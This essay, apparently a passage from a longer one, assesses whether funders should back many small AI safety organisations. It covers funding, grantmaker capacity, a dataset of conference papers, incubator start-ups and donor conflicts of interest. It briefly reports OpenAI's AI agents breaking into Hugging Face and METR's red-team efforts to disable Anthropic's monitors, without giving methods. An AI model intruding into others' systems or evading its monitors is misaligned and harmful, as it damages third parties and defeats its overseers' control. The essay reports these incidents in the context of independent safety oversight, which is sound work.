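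Hobbhahn's post recommended that groups consult trusted outsiders and disclose sensitive results carefully. Consultation would help most if all the groups asked the same people, because their mistakes would then no longer be independent. The calculation also exaggerates the risk, because few discoveries are that dangerous and 47 groups are very unlikely to all make the same one.

Others feared that new groups would employ researchers who could do more on the safety teams of the leading AI companies. Hobbhahn replied that the researchers could leave at any time, and that the companies had more money, prestige and computing power to attract them. His reply is convincing about the companies, but the same freedom to leave means that small groups can easily lose their best people. They can also take people from funders and from each other. Cotra, for example, later joined METR.

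Finally, a safety group might speed up the development of AI. Hobbhahn thought funders might have become cautious after Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a large early grant and OpenAI became one of the leading AI developers. He answered that an organisation with less than about $50 million could not train anything close to the best models, and that funders could choose leaders with a record of caring about safety. But a group can help AI companies without training a large model, by publishing a method they can use. Hobbhahn acknowledged that interpretability research and the AI agents that evaluators build for their tests could have this effect. More safety groups have also raised over $50 million than in 2023, including METR, Goodfire and Resolution, though training a leading model has probably become more expensive too.

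### What the funders replied in 2023

Cotra commented on the post that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, including on some new organisations, but that founders should not expect to raise money from it easily. One reason was a shortage of staff. She had begun making grants in November 2022 and spent her first few months on applicants who had lost FTX money, mostly academics. After that, renewals and proposals referred by existing advisers took up much of her time. She had not invited open applications, because she could not have kept up with them.

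She also had doubts about new organisations themselves. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for them because, in its experience, they often led to complications that grants for academic research or a career change did not, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. She was very uncertain how to approach such grants, and her senior colleagues had not had time to agree on a policy, so each proposal needed fresh thought and took even longer.

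Cotra did not describe the complications, so outsiders cannot tell how serious they were. Most of her other reasons concern Open Philanthropy's own capacity and have little to do with how good the groups were. A strong team might never have been properly considered without a recommendation from one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. New groups could still get funding, however, since Open Philanthropy had given Apollo its start-up grant three months earlier.

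A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), speaking personally, was less encouraging. The fund was short of money and needed a new chair to give it a clearer strategy. Even if it roughly doubled its fundraising, the manager expected it to fund existing grantees and independent researchers who fell below its current bar before it supported most new organisations. That would expand independent research, which Hobbhahn regarded as a stopgap and wanted to replace.

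The manager suspected that a lack of staff was holding Open Philanthropy back, but was not sure it was trying very hard to hire. By mid-October, Open Philanthropy was advertising more than 20 jobs working on global catastrophic risks. In *New roles on my team*, Cotra wrote that three jobs on her technical safety team had been added since the first announcement two weeks earlier.

Hobbhahn had proposed a compromise that might have suited both funders. A donor wary of starting an organisation could fund a temporary working group, which could become an organisation later if it did well. Open Philanthropy was already more willing to fund individuals than new organisations, and funding a working group would have been only a little more than making several individual grants.

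### What founders and staff would otherwise have done

Hobbhahn's argument that little is lost when an organisation fails depends on its staff having had no other way to contribute. Some of his readers and their friends were in this position, and their alternative was an ordinary technology job. One reader worked outside AI safety and would have taken a pay cut to join the field. Another had friends with PhDs who disliked their software jobs and would have joined an interpretability laboratory for a year if someone had paid for it.

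People who had already been through a training programme had more options. Ten of the 18 MATS scholars who answered questions after the 2024 extension were doing independent research or PhDs. They may have been less productive than in a team, but many were probably still working on AI safety. One reader pointed out that universities offered another route, since 28% of people who finished AI doctorates in the United States took academic jobs.

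Founders are likely to have had better alternatives than the people they hired, because the abilities needed to start a group are useful to other employers. They also took the largest personal risk. In 2026 one commenter recalled that people had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations when FTX's money appeared, then found funding harder to get when it vanished. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career decisions they regretted and could not easily reverse. Hobbhahn's argument left out this harm, which is real even though the number is uncertain.

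### Whether anyone can judge groups in advance

If funders could reliably pick the best groups, they would have little reason to back many small ones. Hobbhahn made a prediction that can now be checked, naming two lines of research so promising that he would have given $500,000 or more for a year's work. One was Hoogland's, which became Timaeus, and the other came from the research lead of Cadenza Labs. Timaeus soon found funding and later merged into the far richer Resolution, while McAleese lists Cadenza with three full-time-equivalent staff in 2025. Timaeus therefore attracted much more support, but this is stronger evidence of funders' opinions than of which research was better.

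Redwood Research, which was older than most groups in the wave, shows how opinions can change. In 2023 it was shrinking and had attracted criticism, though Hobbhahn still called it a mostly successful experiment because it had trained many researchers. In 2026 it investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then it was running on a $36 million grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). A donor who had given up on Redwood in 2023 would probably have regretted it. But Redwood needed at least one large funder to keep believing in it, so its history also suggests that some grantmakers could recognise a good group.

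An Open Philanthropy staff member later wrote that when it looked for technical projects it had missed, it found surprisingly few that were both excellent and ready to fund. Yet Julian Hazell, who works there, reported that its technical safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025 as it tripled the size of the team, and that the impact of each dollar stayed about the same. In both cases the funder was judging its own grants. Both accounts could be true if good projects often need a grantmaker to seek them out and help shape them, since a funder that waited for finished proposals would then miss many of them.

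### Whether small groups do work that others do not

A 2026 dataset provides a rough test. Its compilers used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers.

| Year | AI safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
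| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

From 2022 to 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's estimate of technical staff only doubled. Most of the growth must have come from people he didn't count. The compilers also searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found links in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 (16%) they could retrieve from 2026. They thought they had missed about a tenth of the organisations' links, which would barely change the result.

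When the compilers credited each paper to one lead organisation, MATS had the most, with 48, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. This method favoured MATS, because the compilers could credit a training programme named only in the acknowledgments but credited a company only if its staff had led the work. If each paper is instead credited to every organisation with which an author was affiliated, Google DeepMind had 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. By either method, small research groups produced only a small part of the safety research at these conferences.

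Small groups may have contributed more on subjects that universities seem to overlook. The dataset contains 657 papers on interpretability, but only 34 on scheming and deception, Apollo's speciality, and nine on AI control, Redwood's speciality. The dataset leaves out reports, preprints and blog posts, where small groups publish much of their work, so it cannot show how much of the research on these subjects is theirs.

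Conference papers also don't reflect the kind of work for which independence matters most. A university might have studied monitoring software as well as METR did, but few outsiders have, like METR, spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable its monitors. Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agents also needed an outsider, since OpenAI could not have provided an independent account of its own failure. Both are strong examples of useful outside groups, but METR and Redwood had by then grown well beyond the size of a typical newcomer, so they are better evidence for a few well-funded independent groups than for dozens of tiny ones.

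### Anthropic's money and the calls for new projects

In 2026 the prospect of very large donations revived the argument for founding more groups. Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put their combined pledge at $37.8 billion. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the company's valuation reached $1.5 trillion and the pledge rose to $112 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to América TeVé's *El debut bursátil récord de Anthropic impulsa una ola filantrópica*.

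Anthropic also promised 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, to a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches its employees' gifts of shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the value of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what donors intend to give. That figure covers every cause, including global health and animal welfare. If 1% of that money went to new five-person AI safety groups costing $1 million a year each, it would pay for 370 groups with 1,850 staff, more than the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the entire field in 2025.

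That spring, one essayist told people with a vision for something new that funding conditions for AI safety organisations had never been better. The essayist thought the field most needed founders and independent grantmakers in areas the main funders had neglected. Another writer called for much more ambitious projects of many kinds, including lobbying organisations, new grant programmes, charity incubators and work on how society could cope with very rapid progress in AI. Both writers were less worried about unemployed researchers than Hobbhahn had been. They feared that money would arrive before there were enough organisations able to use it.

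A donor who replied to the second essay thought this got the order wrong, because it is very hard to build an organisation that can handle large sums before it has any money. Another reader thought most organisations should start small and take on more money as they learn, since few can spend millions well in their first couple of years. If so, even a plan for large institutions would require founding many small organisations first.

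The money may also arrive later than people expect, or there may be less of it. ABC News reported that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders' pledges are not legally binding. The donor who questioned the order offered to bet at even odds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would give less than $1 billion by June 2027. Another commenter had spoken to about half a dozen founders of global wellbeing charities, and none had mentioned new interest from Anthropic's staff. A founder who gave up a secure job in 2026 expecting this money would run some of the same risk as those who had relied on FTX.

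### Whether grantmaking can keep up

Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were seriously assessing AI safety grants. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical team had three grant investigators for more than $140 million a year, or about $47 million each. If every grant had been $500,000, the top of Hobbhahn's range for a starter package, each investigator would have had to make about 93 a year. Large grants to established groups are much quicker to make, so a shortage of grantmakers works against small new groups even when there is plenty of money.

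One writer argued that hiring more grantmakers would not solve this, because the number needed rises with the number of grants. The writer, who disclaimed expertise in managing funds, proposed paying for results. A donor could offer a prize or a smaller bounty for a particular technical achievement, or promise to subsidise purchases of a safety tool once one had been built to a given standard. The writer also wanted an accelerator that would offer many start-ups the same terms, as Y Combinator does. Prizes can attract people, as when 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight.

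But the teams paid for that work themselves, and only one won the prize. Unemployed researchers, whom Hobbhahn wanted to help, could rarely afford to take part. Donors would also have to specify the result they wanted, which is easier for a spacecraft than for an AI system that may be hiding its aims. Bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 look more practical for tasks such as repeating a published experiment. They would suit the new teams that Hobbhahn hoped would start with other people's research.

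### Catalyze's eleven groups

Incubators try to solve several of these problems at once by training founders, introducing them to each other and presenting them to donors. One of Hobbhahn's readers had asked for an AI safety version of Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities. Catalyze Impact ran a pilot of such a programme in London in the winter of 2024–25, and it produced eleven organisations. Some already had their first funding when Catalyze announced them publicly.

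Their plans varied widely. TamperSec was building a box to protect AI hardware from tampering, More Light wanted to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and Netholabs was recording the brains of mice as a step towards copying a brain in software. But some plans overlapped. Lyra Research and a start-up that had not revealed its name both planned to automate safety research with AI agents, while Luthien and Wiser Human both worked on AI control. Most of the eleven listed a single founder, although finding a co-founder is one of the main reasons to join an incubator.

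Nine of the organisations Catalyze introduced asked for up to about $5.3 million in total, roughly as much as three average Coefficient Giving grants in 2025. Two or three useful organisations would probably justify that amount, but it is too early to say whether Catalyze has produced them. Luthien has the clearest record so far. It received a seed grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and was still operating in 2026, by then as a company. TamperSec had built two versions of its hardware by the time Catalyze introduced it, and hoped to have a product ready for sale in 2025. The other nine had mostly described research they intended to do.

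### Donors with ties to AI companies

Hobbhahn wanted many groups so that the field would not depend on a few people's judgement. That benefit shrinks if the groups all rely on similar donors. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and that many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. Donations from Anthropic's employees could make funding less concentrated, but many of those employees share the existing funders' outlook and have a financial interest in one of the companies that safety groups examine.

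Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy recommends outside reviewers and requires that they have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. A group that depended on donations from Anthropic employees would find it harder to publish a damaging review, even if no donor asked for a favourable one.

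Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to slow AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Transformer, which reported her accusation, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but a spokesperson said he and Tuna had moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Anthropic's new fund is unlikely to help campaigners much either. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, the company will own and control the fund and has said it will not use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

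Safety groups have different policies on taking money from AI companies and their employees. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from these companies' employees. METR can be strict because it has plenty of money from other donors. A new evaluation group with three staff and six months of money left would find it much harder to refuse such donations.
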